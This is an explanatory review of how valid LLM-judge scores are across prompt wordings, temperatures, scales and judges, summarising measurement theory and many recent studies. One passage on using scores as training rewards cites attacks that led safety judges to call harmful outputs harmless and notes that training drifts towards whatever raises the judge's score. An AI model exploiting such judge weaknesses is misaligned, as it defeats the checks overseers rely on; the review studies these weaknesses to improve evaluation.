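# Validity of LLM evaluator scores across prompts, scoring formats, judges and instruments

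## What is an LLM evaluator score, and what would make it valid?

A large language model (LLM) used to assess text is called an LLM judge, or LLM evaluator. It receives the text, an instruction on how to assess it and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a score, a label or a choice between two texts. The text may be a translation, a chatbot's reply, a student's essay or the log of an AI agent's actions during a task.

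LLM judges are a recent but already common way to evaluate generated text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Less than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025, when 43% used human raters. LLM judges usually cost less than people and can assess open-ended answers that have no single correct wording. They are now used for more than evaluation, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a division of their uses into three: measuring how well a system performs, improving a model during training, and producing or labelling data.

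### From an answer to a decision

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) used an LLM to score 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten claims, and each claim has a decoy, a sentence on the same sub-topic that asserts something slightly different. Zhu assembled the answers from claims and decoys, so the correct ("gold") verdict on every claim was recorded before any judge saw the text. The judge, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, returned YES or NO for each claim. An answer's score is its number of YES verdicts, from 0 to 10, and a team could decide that a score of six or more passes.

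Now suppose that an answer contains five of its ten claims and a decoy for a sixth. The judge mistakes the decoy for the claim and returns six YES verdicts, and the answer passes when it should have failed. Most of the errors in Zhu's data ran in this direction. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so totals came out 0.46 points too high on average. With a pass mark of six, 90.0% of the pass-or-fail decisions matched gold. With a pass mark of four the figure was 96.1%, from the very same verdicts. Another 30 of the 210 answers got no usable score, because the judge's output did not contain ten clean verdicts. (Zhu made the answers hard on purpose. On an easier earlier set, judges from the same model family correlated with gold at 0.99 or better.)

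A score's construct is the property it should measure, which here is the amount of required content in the answer. Zhu's judge scores one answer at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. In pairwise scoring, a judge sees two answers and chooses between them.

### Channel and instrument

Repeating Zhu's exercise would require keeping much more than the checklist the same. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Agent Step Value*, call the full configuration behind a measurement an evaluation channel. It consists of the exact version of the judge, the prompt, any material added to the input (such as a quotation from a source or another model's summary), the scale, the settings (such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is) and the readout. The readout is the form in which the score is taken from the judge: a written number, a label, a choice between two answers, or the probabilities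 that the model assigns to possible next tokens, the word fragments it writes in.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) divide the list into more specific items in *LLJ Cards*, a documentation scheme for judges. They ask users to record the date they accessed the model, the role the prompt gives the judge, the definition of each criterion, and the formula for the final score. The date matters because providers update hosted models without notice.

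An instrument is a scoring procedure for a stated construct, with its criteria, scale and type of judge. One instrument can run through many channels. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on scoring requests written by learners of English, distinguishes instruments by the construct they measure. Reordering the grade descriptions, giving the judge another role or requesting another output format does not change the instrument, but a paraphrase that adds a criterion makes "a different instrument, not a different prompt". For example, a helpfulness prompt with the extra line "reward brevity" no longer measures helpfulness alone.

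A change of scale is an intermediate case. Kishore's equivalent prompts all share one scale, so moving from 1–5 to 1–100 creates a second instrument for the same construct. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two sets of scores are interchangeable.

This boundary is unclear in real prompts. Researchers often test judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. Its annotators rated "fluency" from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues compare this instruction with those that later studies gave to LLM judges. One study asked about grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, on a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but named the lowest grade "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no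 definition and asked which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage". Adding spelling and punctuation arguably just makes "well written" more specific, but fluency relative to a passage is probably a different construct under the same name, because it brings in the source text, which the annotators' instruction left out. No formula settles such cases. Kishore advises fixing the criteria first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects scores.

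### Constant shifts and reversals

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements and across changes that should not affect them. The narrowest check is repeat disagreement, which is how often the judge changes its verdict when it receives exactly the same request again. A judge can do well on this check even if its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its prompt.

The invented numbers below are the average scores out of ten that one judge gave two systems, A and B, under three wordings of a prompt. Assume repeat disagreement is zero, so none of the differences is noise.

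| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Prompt 2 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Prompt 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |

Prompt 2 gives both systems one point less than prompt 1 does. A constant tendency to score high or low, in a prompt or a judge, is called severity. Judges can differ widely in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve judges on student essays, reports a spread of 219 points on the 0–1000 scale of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Severity cancels when we subtract B's score from A's under a single prompt, but not when the scores come from different prompts. A scores 6 under prompt 2 and B scores 6 under prompt 1, so they appear tied, although A leads by a point under either prompt.

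Prompts 1 and 3 are equally severe, since the two systems' average score is 6.5 under each, but the ranking reverses. This is an interaction, meaning that the channel's effect differs between the systems being scored. Its size is the change in A's lead from Prompt 1 to Prompt 3, here −1 − (+1) = −2, and Zhang and Li build an audit on the four scores used to calculate it. An interaction doesn't have to reverse the ranking. If A's lead had shrunk from 1 point to 0.2, that would also have been an interaction.

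The distinction between severity and interactions affects which repairs work. Linking uses items that two judges or versions have both scored to put their scores on one scale. It can remove a constant shift, but adding a constant to prompt 3's scores will never restore A's lead. Pooling combines scores from several prompts, judges or instruments into one number. Pooling prompts 1 and 3 gives A and B 6.5 each, which hides the disagreement. The generalizability coefficient, a common summary of reliability for ranking, is the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between the objects. Interactions lower it, but severity does not.

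### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The table doesn't show whether prompt 1 or prompt 3 ranks the systems correctly. That is a question of validity, so more repetitions would not answer it. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two ways a score can fail to measure its construct. It can leave out part of the construct, or it can respond to something else, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This variance is itself reliable. A judge that always adds a point for length will add it on every repetition, and if the construct is correctness, the point is wrong each time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, accordingly require a valid judge to keep its verdict under an edit that preserves the construct and to change it under a minimal edit that alters the construct.

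Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning of test scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself, and that it can differ from one population or setting to another. By the same reasoning, an LLM judge should not be called "valid" in itself. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turned this idea into a procedure. The first step is to write out the claim as an argument, with every inference and assumption between the raw response and the conclusion, and the second is to examine each one.

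Take an answer that scores six in Zhu's exercise. The conclusion that it deserves to pass rests on at least four steps:

1. The judge's verdicts match what the answer contains.
2. The total would be similar with another ten claims about the same topic.
3. Stating such claims is what one means by a good answer.
4. Six is good enough for whatever a pass leads to.

Gold labels are relevant to the first step but not to the third, which needs someone who knows the subject. The fourth requires examining consequences. Kane adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, and that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it.

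Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. Messick deliberately included consequences in construct validity. Kane's version is less open to the objection, because it allows the interpretation of a score to be sound even when a particular use of it is not. The choice of terminology matters little for LLM judges, because on either view, evidence that a score tracks fluency does not show that the score makes a good training reward.

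### Four uses, four kinds of evidence

Ranking systems is the least demanding use of evaluator scores. If every system goes through the same channel, severity cancels out of the differences between their scores, and one needs to show that those differences keep their sign under other acceptable prompts and judges. In the invented table, prompt 2 preserves the ranking, but prompt 3 changes it and so undermines this use of the scores.

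The opposite is true with a threshold. If the pass mark is 6, system B passes under prompt 1 but fails under prompt 2, while both systems pass under prompt 3. A threshold requires scores at the right level, especially near the pass mark, and so requires trusted labels there. For this case, Kishore recommends a separate statistic, the dependability coefficient, which counts severity as error. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) makes a related distinction for scores of research manuscripts. It reports the signed difference from human ratings, the absolute distance from the human average for each paper, and the agreement in ordering, because each supports a different interpretation of the score.

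Labelling single items is harder still, because independent errors partly cancel in an average over many answers but not in a label on one answer. Zhu's judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, but 25 of its 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist lines, so the overall rate is a poor guide for an answer judged on one of those lines. Labelling single items therefore requires error rates by type of item and direction of error.

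Using scores to label data, select outputs or reward a model in training is called supervisory use. When scores are used as rewards, the model shifts its outputs towards whatever the judge scores highly, so the judge may soon face texts unlike any on which people checked it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to the text led safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. Those changes were deliberate attacks, but training also favours changes that raise the score, even without any intent to deceive the judge. Good agreement with human raters on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that scores are valid as rewards.

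### Measurement before machine learning

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have faced for decades with concepts such as democracy or ideology. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. The first level is the background concept, which is the loose set of meanings a word carries. The second is the systematized concept, which is an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The third level is the instruments, and the fourth is the measurements.

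Wallach and colleagues' running example is text that demeans social groups. To systematize this concept, a researcher chooses the groups and lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The instrument is a procedure for counting those patterns. Because the definition and the instrument are separate, a critic can object that the definition omits slurs without understanding the code, and an engineer can find a bug in the counting without revisiting the definition. In their view, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. A judge prompt that reads "rate the helpfulness from 1 to 10" skips the same step, because it leaves the definition of helpfulness to the judge.

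They also address whether it is enough to test an instrument on labelled data, as some engineers already do. Such a test covers one narrow sense of validity. One would also want to know, for instance, whether the scores differ from measurements of neighbouring concepts, such as merely hostile text, and would have to ask again in every new context.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies the same theory to LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the judges' popularity: that they can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. Researchers had studied reliability at length, for example by testing whether a judge favours the answer it sees first, but for validity they had mostly relied on correlation with human ratings. This correlation is evidence of validity, but it is only as good as the ratings, and studies of human evaluation had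 already found vague instructions and undefined criteria.

The paper is based on a qualitative reading of commonly cited work, so it cannot show how widespread the gap is. Counts from other reviews mostly support its finding. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. They found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used an LLM judge at least in part, and that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what the article claimed. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found no bias testing in 36 of 49 studies.

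Yang and colleagues found that 16% of the 2025 papers compared an LLM judge with human evaluation, about a third as many as used a judge. They extracted these figures with language models, whose answers on this point matched those of human annotators in 88.9% of a sample of 90 papers. When researchers made the comparison, judges agreed with humans on overall quality, but agreement dropped sharply on narrower criteria such as fluency.

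## How much does rewording the instruction change the verdict?

A raw count of changed verdicts reveals little about the effect of wording, because a judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical judges that each choose answer A half of the time. The first chooses at random, with equal odds, under every wording. The second never changes its verdict under a given wording, but half of the wordings make it choose A and the other half make it choose B. If either judge receives an item under two wordings drawn at random, its verdicts will differ half of the time. Repeating a request without changing it distinguishes the two judges, because the first will disagree with itself half of the time and the second never will.

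In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the policy that a judge had to apply. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed roughly 7% to 9% of its verdicts, but it also changed 6.8% when it received the same request again, because hosted models are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts overall, but only 0.7% when the request was repeated, so the wording mattered more for Haiku than for GPT-5.4-mini. To measure the effect of wording, subtract the disagreement between repeats from the disagreement between wordings.

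### The cost of a paraphrase

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much rewording the instruction changes the verdicts of 25 judges from eight vendors. Their benchmark has 880 items from four human-labeled collections. Depending on the task, the judge decides whether a statement is true, rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two chatbot replies. Each item comes with two of the task's five prompt wordings. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" might become "Is the following statement accurate?", while the statement stays the same. The judge receives each wording twice.

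The endpoint is agreement across wordings minus agreement on repeats, so a negative number means that rewording costs agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of repeats but on only 79.2% of reworded requests, which makes its endpoint −0.206. The means over judges were:

| Task | Items | Mean endpoint | Loss above 0.02 after clustering by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | −0.181 | yes |
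| Factuality | 250 | −0.057 | yes |
| Preference | 130 | −0.045 | not established |
| Relevance | 250 | −0.034 | not established |

The last column needs some explanation. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. All four tasks pass it if the judges count as 25 independent pieces of evidence. But seven of them come from one vendor, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods. Clustering by vendor makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and then only coherence and factuality pass. (All four losses still differ from zero. That is a weak result, since any rewording that shifts the verdict probabilities at all produces a true loss above zero.)

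Part of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, because merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduces the loss from 0.181 to 0.074. The loss also varies widely by judge, from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B among the coherence results that the team considers readable. Larger models are not reliably steadier. On relevance, Qwen 3 lost 0.032 with 8 billion parameters, 0.004 with 14 billion and 0.036 with 32 billion.

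A small loss of agreement from rewording is hard to interpret when a judge's ratings already vary under the same wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its own coherence rating only 67.0% of the time and matched it across wordings 61.6% of the time. This loss of 0.054 is small only because there was so little agreement to lose. The team therefore does not interpret any result with repeat agreement below 90%, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task with an endpoint. This rule somewhat favours their headline result, since the coherence loss would be 0.158 without it.

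The same problem explains why the measured loss shrank on all four tasks when the team ran Haiku again through an agent harness, software that operates a model as an agent. This harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but agreement on repeats fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured loss therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although the judge had become less consistent in both respects. An estimate from direct requests to a model thus may not hold for the harness in which the judge will actually run.

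### Do the two wordings ask the same question?

A changed verdict is a fault in the judge only if both prompts ask the same question. One factuality prompt in the first version of JudgeSense asked whether a text contained errors, so the right answer for an accurate text was NO to that prompt and YES to the others. The benchmark counted this as disagreement, so a judge that answered both correctly looked unstable. The apparent error rate was nearly the same for every judge, which suggests that the benchmark was at fault rather than the judges.

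That version also used 75 items that were hard-coded in the source code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks. In the pairwise tasks the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always replied "A" got a perfect score. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version after review. They also retracted its conclusion, based on three models from a single vendor, that the task matters more than the judge.

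The new version automatically checks that both wordings request the same labels, in the same direction and with the task's own vocabulary. But nobody has independently confirmed that its forty pairs of wordings are equivalent in meaning, as the team acknowledges. For example, the preference prompts use both "better" and "of higher quality", and a short reply that does the job might be the better response without being the one of higher quality. This objection is weakest for the coherence prompts, where the effect is largest. All five name coherence, use a scale from 1 to 5 and label its ends "incoherent" and "very coherent". It is hard to see a difference in meaning between "Rate the coherence of this text" and "Score this text's coherence".

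Weng and colleagues tested judges that read a log of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. The rewrites meant to preserve the policy's meaning changed the sentence structure, replaced "must not" with phrases such as "is prohibited from", or moved exceptions into a separate section at the front. Three human annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the force of each obligation, the exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. The team regenerated any rewrite that the annotators did not unanimously approve.

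These rewrites changed 3.5% to 7.6% of the verdicts of three small judges, beyond the disagreement found when the same prompt was repeated. For GPT-5.4-mini the excess was 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9.1%. (The abstract gives this as the maximum, but the results also include a figure of 10.4%, for changes of sentence structure with Gemini 3 Flash.) In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called this unsafe every time under the original policy but safe when the exceptions came first, although they were irrelevant to the case. Here the rewording apparently corrected the verdict, so rewording does not always make verdicts worse.

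As a control, the team also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, to catch any judge that passed the first test only because it ignored the policy. The judges passed this control. Between 32.0% and 70.5% of the small judges' verdicts changed, and all but one of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe. Every judge reacted at least three times as strongly to this change as to any of the equivalent rewrites, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". The smaller reaction is still a defect, since equivalent rewrites should not change verdicts at all.

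They also tested a larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, and equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than repeats of the same instruction did. They still rate it "Fragile" because 31% of the verdicts that changed under equivalent rewrites were on clear-cut cases. That percentage isn't corrected for the changes that also occur on repeats. Since the rewrites added no changes beyond those, the changes are probably ordinary noise between runs, which is a real problem but isn't caused by the wording.

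A judge's robustness to rewording can depend on the policy it is applying. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges under the main policy but the most sensitive under a second policy with a different structure.

### What temperature zero does

Teams often set a judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts consistent. Feng and colleagues tested how this affects the judge's sensitivity to wording. They asked Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to choose between two answers for each of 40 items. They used 48 wordings of the instruction, showed the answers in both orders, and repeated every combination four times.

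A "second-order response law", in their terminology, describes how a judge's verdict probabilities vary from one wording to another. Take two verdicts on the same item, each with a wording and an order drawn at random. The chance that they differ is the total disagreement, and it splits exactly into four parts:

- Call variation is repeat disagreement.
- Prompt variation is the part due to wording, after averaging over both orders.
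- Order variation is the part due to which answer comes first.
- Prompt–order interaction is what remains when the preference for a position is stronger under some wordings than under others.

For prompt variation, let *P*<sub>k</sub> be the list of verdict probabilities under wording *k*, averaged over both orders, and let *p̄* be the mean of these lists over all *K* wordings. Prompt variation is the mean squared distance between them:

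$$U_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert P_k-\bar p\rVert^2$$

It is zero when every wording gives the same probabilities. The difficulty is that nobody observes probabilities, only frequencies from a few calls. Two wordings that both give answer A a 50% chance may easily produce three A's out of four and one A out of four. Putting these frequencies into the formula counts luck as an effect of wording. With *R* calls per combination of wording and order, the average inflation is

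$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\times U_{\text{call}}$$

In the Qwen experiment, *K* is 48 and *R* is 4, so the multiplier is 0.122. At temperature 1, call variation was 0.354, which inflated the estimate of prompt variation by 0.043. The corrected estimate was 0.011 and the uncorrected one 0.055. At temperature 0, call variation fell to 0.006 and the inflation almost vanished, but the corrected estimate rose to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate therefore stayed at 0.055, even though the corrected one was 4.79 times as high as at temperature 1 (interval 3.3 to 8.5).

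The correction estimates agreement without pairing any call with itself. To check it, the team labelled identical prompts as different wordings, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. The correction can also reverse a comparison between judges. In a separate test, Qwen appeared more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3, an open Google model (0.025 versus 0.019). After correction, Qwen was less sensitive (0.005 versus 0.018).

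Why would a lower temperature make wording matter more? Feng and colleagues give a model with two wordings. The judge leans towards A under wording 1 and equally strongly towards B under wording 2. If the strength of the leaning is *a*, the probability of choosing A at temperature *T* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−a/T</sup>) under wording 1, and the reverse under wording 2. With *a* = 1 the numbers are:

| Temperature | Chance of A, wording 1 | Chance of A, wording 2 | Call variation | Prompt variation |
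|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.393 | 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.013 | 0.487 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |

Random variation within each wording and the fixed difference between wordings always add up to 0.5. Lowering the temperature does not change which verdict each wording leans towards, but it turns random variation into a fixed difference between wordings. If both wordings leaned towards A, a lower temperature would bring their verdicts together, so it does not have to increase the difference. The difference did increase in both models that the team tested, though by only 0.014 for Gemma 4, and it increased again on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings.

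For the two wordings in the table, agreement across wordings minus agreement on repeats is −0.21 at temperature 1 and −0.97 at temperature 0.2. Added randomness makes the measured loss of agreement smaller even when the judge's leanings are the same. This may explain Haiku's result in the agent harness, though that experiment does not establish the mechanism.

Setting the temperature to zero did raise Qwen's overall agreement between single verdicts under different wordings, from 0.57 to 0.71. But the remaining disagreement is systematic, so sending the same prompt many times will not average it out.

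Whether a lower temperature improved Qwen's decisions depended on the rule for ties. Each item received four votes, one for each combination of two wordings and two answer orders. A judge that always prefers the answer shown first splits these votes two against two. As the temperature fell, Qwen's order variation rose from 0.055 to 0.178, and the share of such ties rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Temperature zero changed accuracy by −1.9 percentage points when ties counted as abstentions and by +8.0 points when a fair coin decided them. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero by itself, but the 9.84-point gap between them is.

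The main gap in this work, as in JudgeSense, is that people have not checked whether the prompts preserve meaning. Feng and colleagues leave that check to future research.

### Steady averages, changing verdicts

An evaluation's overall score can hide most of this movement. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) demonstrated this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to difficult requests with a baseline model's. Yorke kept 500 requests and both models' answers fixed. The judge was a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts decided whether the request counted as a win, a tie or a loss.

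Three runs with nothing changed gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the outcome changed for an average of 21.2% of requests between any two of them. These changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the tested model and 49 towards the baseline.

This rate is probably high for a judge at temperature zero, because Yorke picked two closely matched models and close verdicts are the most likely to change. A rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties in a separate run, but about 5% of those with the two largest margins. Yorke also cites a study by Krishna Ayyagari in which reruns of four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts.

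Yorke then changed the instructions in three ways and ran all eight combinations at least twice. The changes were telling the judge that the request came from a coding task, making accuracy the main criterion, and asking for only the verdict label, without reasoning. Each row below compares one change with the default instructions.

| Change to the instructions | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns (points) | Change in overall score |
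|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | 23.3% | 3.8 | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 | −0.49 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 28.2 | −4.09 |

The excess is the percentage of outcomes that differ between two prompts, minus the average percentage that change when each prompt is rerun. The label-only prompt and the default differed on 41.6% of outcomes. Reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes for the default and 5.6% for the label-only prompt, so the excess is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points. Choosing by repeatability alone would have favored the label-only prompt over the default, even though its verdicts differ from the default's far more often than those of the other two prompts. Most of the difference comes from ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. Only 4.0% of the requests got the opposite winner.

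These prompts bundle different instructions rather than paraphrasing the same one. Making accuracy the main criterion even creates a different instrument by Kishore's rule. The label-only prompt also drops the instructions for the judge to write its own answer first and to correct mistakes, so we can't attribute the 28.2 points to the missing reasoning alone. The coding description comes closest to a harmless addition. Its excess was 2.2 points on coding requests, where the description is true, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 5.5 points on mathematics requests, where it is false.

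Yorke has almost no correct answers to check the verdicts against, but one programming request included three worked examples. The tested model's code failed all three, and the baseline's code passed them. In an earlier run, the judge using the default prompt had given the failing code a decisive win, then reversed that verdict when the same comparison was repeated unchanged.

### The case that prompt sensitivity is overstated

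Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring. They tested seven language models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt wordings for each, and scored most of the answers in two ways. The first used older methods, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options or search its reply for a string in a fixed format. A model that gives the right answer in unexpected words loses the point, and how often this happens depends on the prompt. The second used an LLM judge that saw the correct answer and decided whether the reply matched it.

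On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across wordings under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average rank correlation between wordings, for four open models, rose from 0.30 under the older scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the older method already recognised equivalent expressions, the two kinds of scoring gave almost the same rank correlation (0.959 and 0.965). This is good evidence that the older scoring caused the large variation on ARC-Challenge. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini made little difference on ARC-Challenge.

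However, Hua and colleagues applied the twelve wordings only to the prompt of the model under test, not to the judge's prompt. The judge also had a much easier task than rating coherence, because it could compare each reply with a correct answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that when a judge replaces rigid matching, it remains unclear how much sensitivity the judge itself adds.

The criticism of rigid matching can still apply to studies of judges, since a program has to read their verdicts too. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between passages, 32.7% of its replies were unreadable in one arm of the comparison and 12.2% in the other. Its apparent sensitivity was therefore largely due to reply format, and the team excludes the result from its conclusions. On coherence, no judge produced more than 0.8% unreadable replies,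 so rigid matching cannot explain a loss of 0.181.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge because it changed the judge's prompt. Two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems under three prompts. One asked for a score from 1 to 10, one used a proof-grading scheme from 0 to 7, and one asked only whether the solution was correct. These prompts differ far more than paraphrases do. The score levels changed, but the rankings of the solutions correlated at 0.912 to 0.961 across prompts.

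Son and colleagues averaged 64 calls for every score. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between repeated calls, and a rank correlation ignores how harsh the scores are overall, so a high correlation was easier to reach than with single verdicts. But averaging does not remove a systematic effect of the prompt, so the correlations are still evidence that the prompt had little influence on how these judges ranked these solutions.

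Most of the apparent conflict arises because rankings can stay stable while verdicts on single items change. Weng and colleagues found both in the same data. Rankings under original and reworded policies correlated at 0.86 to 0.94, while 2.9% to 7.4% of the items switched between pass and fail. Even the data of Hua and colleagues show some changes in single items. Human annotators checked answers to a sample of the questions, and for 27% of these questions, the correctness of the answer differed under at least one of the twelve wordings. The high correlations are therefore reassuring for ranking a few clearly different systems, but not for labelling single items.

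The two sides disagree about whether rewording still affects a good judge once scoring errors and noise are removed. The sceptics' best evidence from human-checked paraphrases is that GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess on safe-or-unsafe verdicts. On the other side, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.180 on coherence, about as much as the average judge, although its prompts had not been checked by people and it ran at its provider's default temperature. The two results come from different models, tasks and scales, so neither refutes the other.

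## How much do the scale and the form of the answer change the score?

Simple arithmetic can put scores from different scales on a common footing. On a scale from a minimum *m* to a maximum *M*, a raw score *s* becomes

$$100\times\frac{s-m}{M-m}$$

so 4 on a 0–5 scale and 8 on a 0–10 scale both become 80. This conversion only works if the judge places an answer at the same relative position on every scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this with 13 scales. Their prompt asked for a single number between a minimum and a maximum, and they changed nothing except those two limits. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and also judged them, on 2,284 items from six benchmarks.

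When the scale changed from 0–5 to another range, 14.2% of the normalized scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number on a 0–5 scale moves a score by at most 10 points, so it does not explain these changes. But the 14.2% is an average over 12 alternatives, including some that few people would choose, such as 0.74 to 1.48, where 24.0% of the scores moved by more than 10 points. For four ordinary alternatives (0–10, 0–50, 0–100 and 0–1000), the rate calculated from the published counts is 9.6% to 10.7%. Kim and colleagues report no rerun of the 0–5 scale, so some of this movement might also appear if the same scale were used twice. A constant level of noise would fit the similar rates across these four ranges.

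The effect was larger on tasks that require more judgement. After adding two benchmarks of everyday requests and writing tasks, the team found that 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on four judgement-heavy benchmarks, compared with 11.8% on four with checkable answers. But the open-ended Arena-Hard averaged 9.9%, less than the 14.6% for AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems. On the 0–5 scale, the judge gave the Arena-Hard answers an average equivalent to 97.4 out of 100, so there may have been few doubtful cases for the scale to affect.

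### Why 7.0 can mean 100 or 80

To explain the largest changes, Kim and colleagues looked at the raw scores on some further ranges, this time with 0–100 as the reference.

| Range | Most frequent raw score | Share of items | Normalized value | Items moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0–7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
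| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |

The judge wrote 7.0 for most items whether the maximum was 7.0 or 7.2. Its opinion of the answers was probably much the same in both cases, but the conversion turned it into 100 on one range and 80 on the other. Odd limits alone do not cause the problem. On the 1.3–2.04 range the judge mostly used the true maximum, and its other favourite, 2.0, still converts to 95. (The 59.2% for 3.7–4.7 is fragile, because a 4.6 lands exactly 10 points below a perfect score. Only 22.7% of those items moved by more than 20 points.)

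Adding an instruction to give the maximum score to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one removed much of the discrepancy between scales. On the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of items more than 10 points away from their 0–5 score fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. A mathematics solution can be fully correct, but an open-ended reply is rarely perfect, so the judge still has to choose a number for "nearly perfect".

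GPT-5-mini scored the answers of eight models on six scales, and the models ranked in the same order on all six, for both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. But changing the scale affected some models' scores more than others. When the scale went from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, the best model's Arena-Hard average fell by 7.2 points and the weakest model's by 12.3, which happened to widen the gap between them. Most of the eight models were also far apart in score, and systems separated by less than a point could still change places.

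### Do rubrics or stronger judges help?

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) studied scales that researchers use. Five models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. The 16 scales differed in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), in whether they allowed decimals, and in whether they had zero in the middle or no negative numbers. Changing just one of these features moved the normalized score by about a tenth of the scale on average, and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

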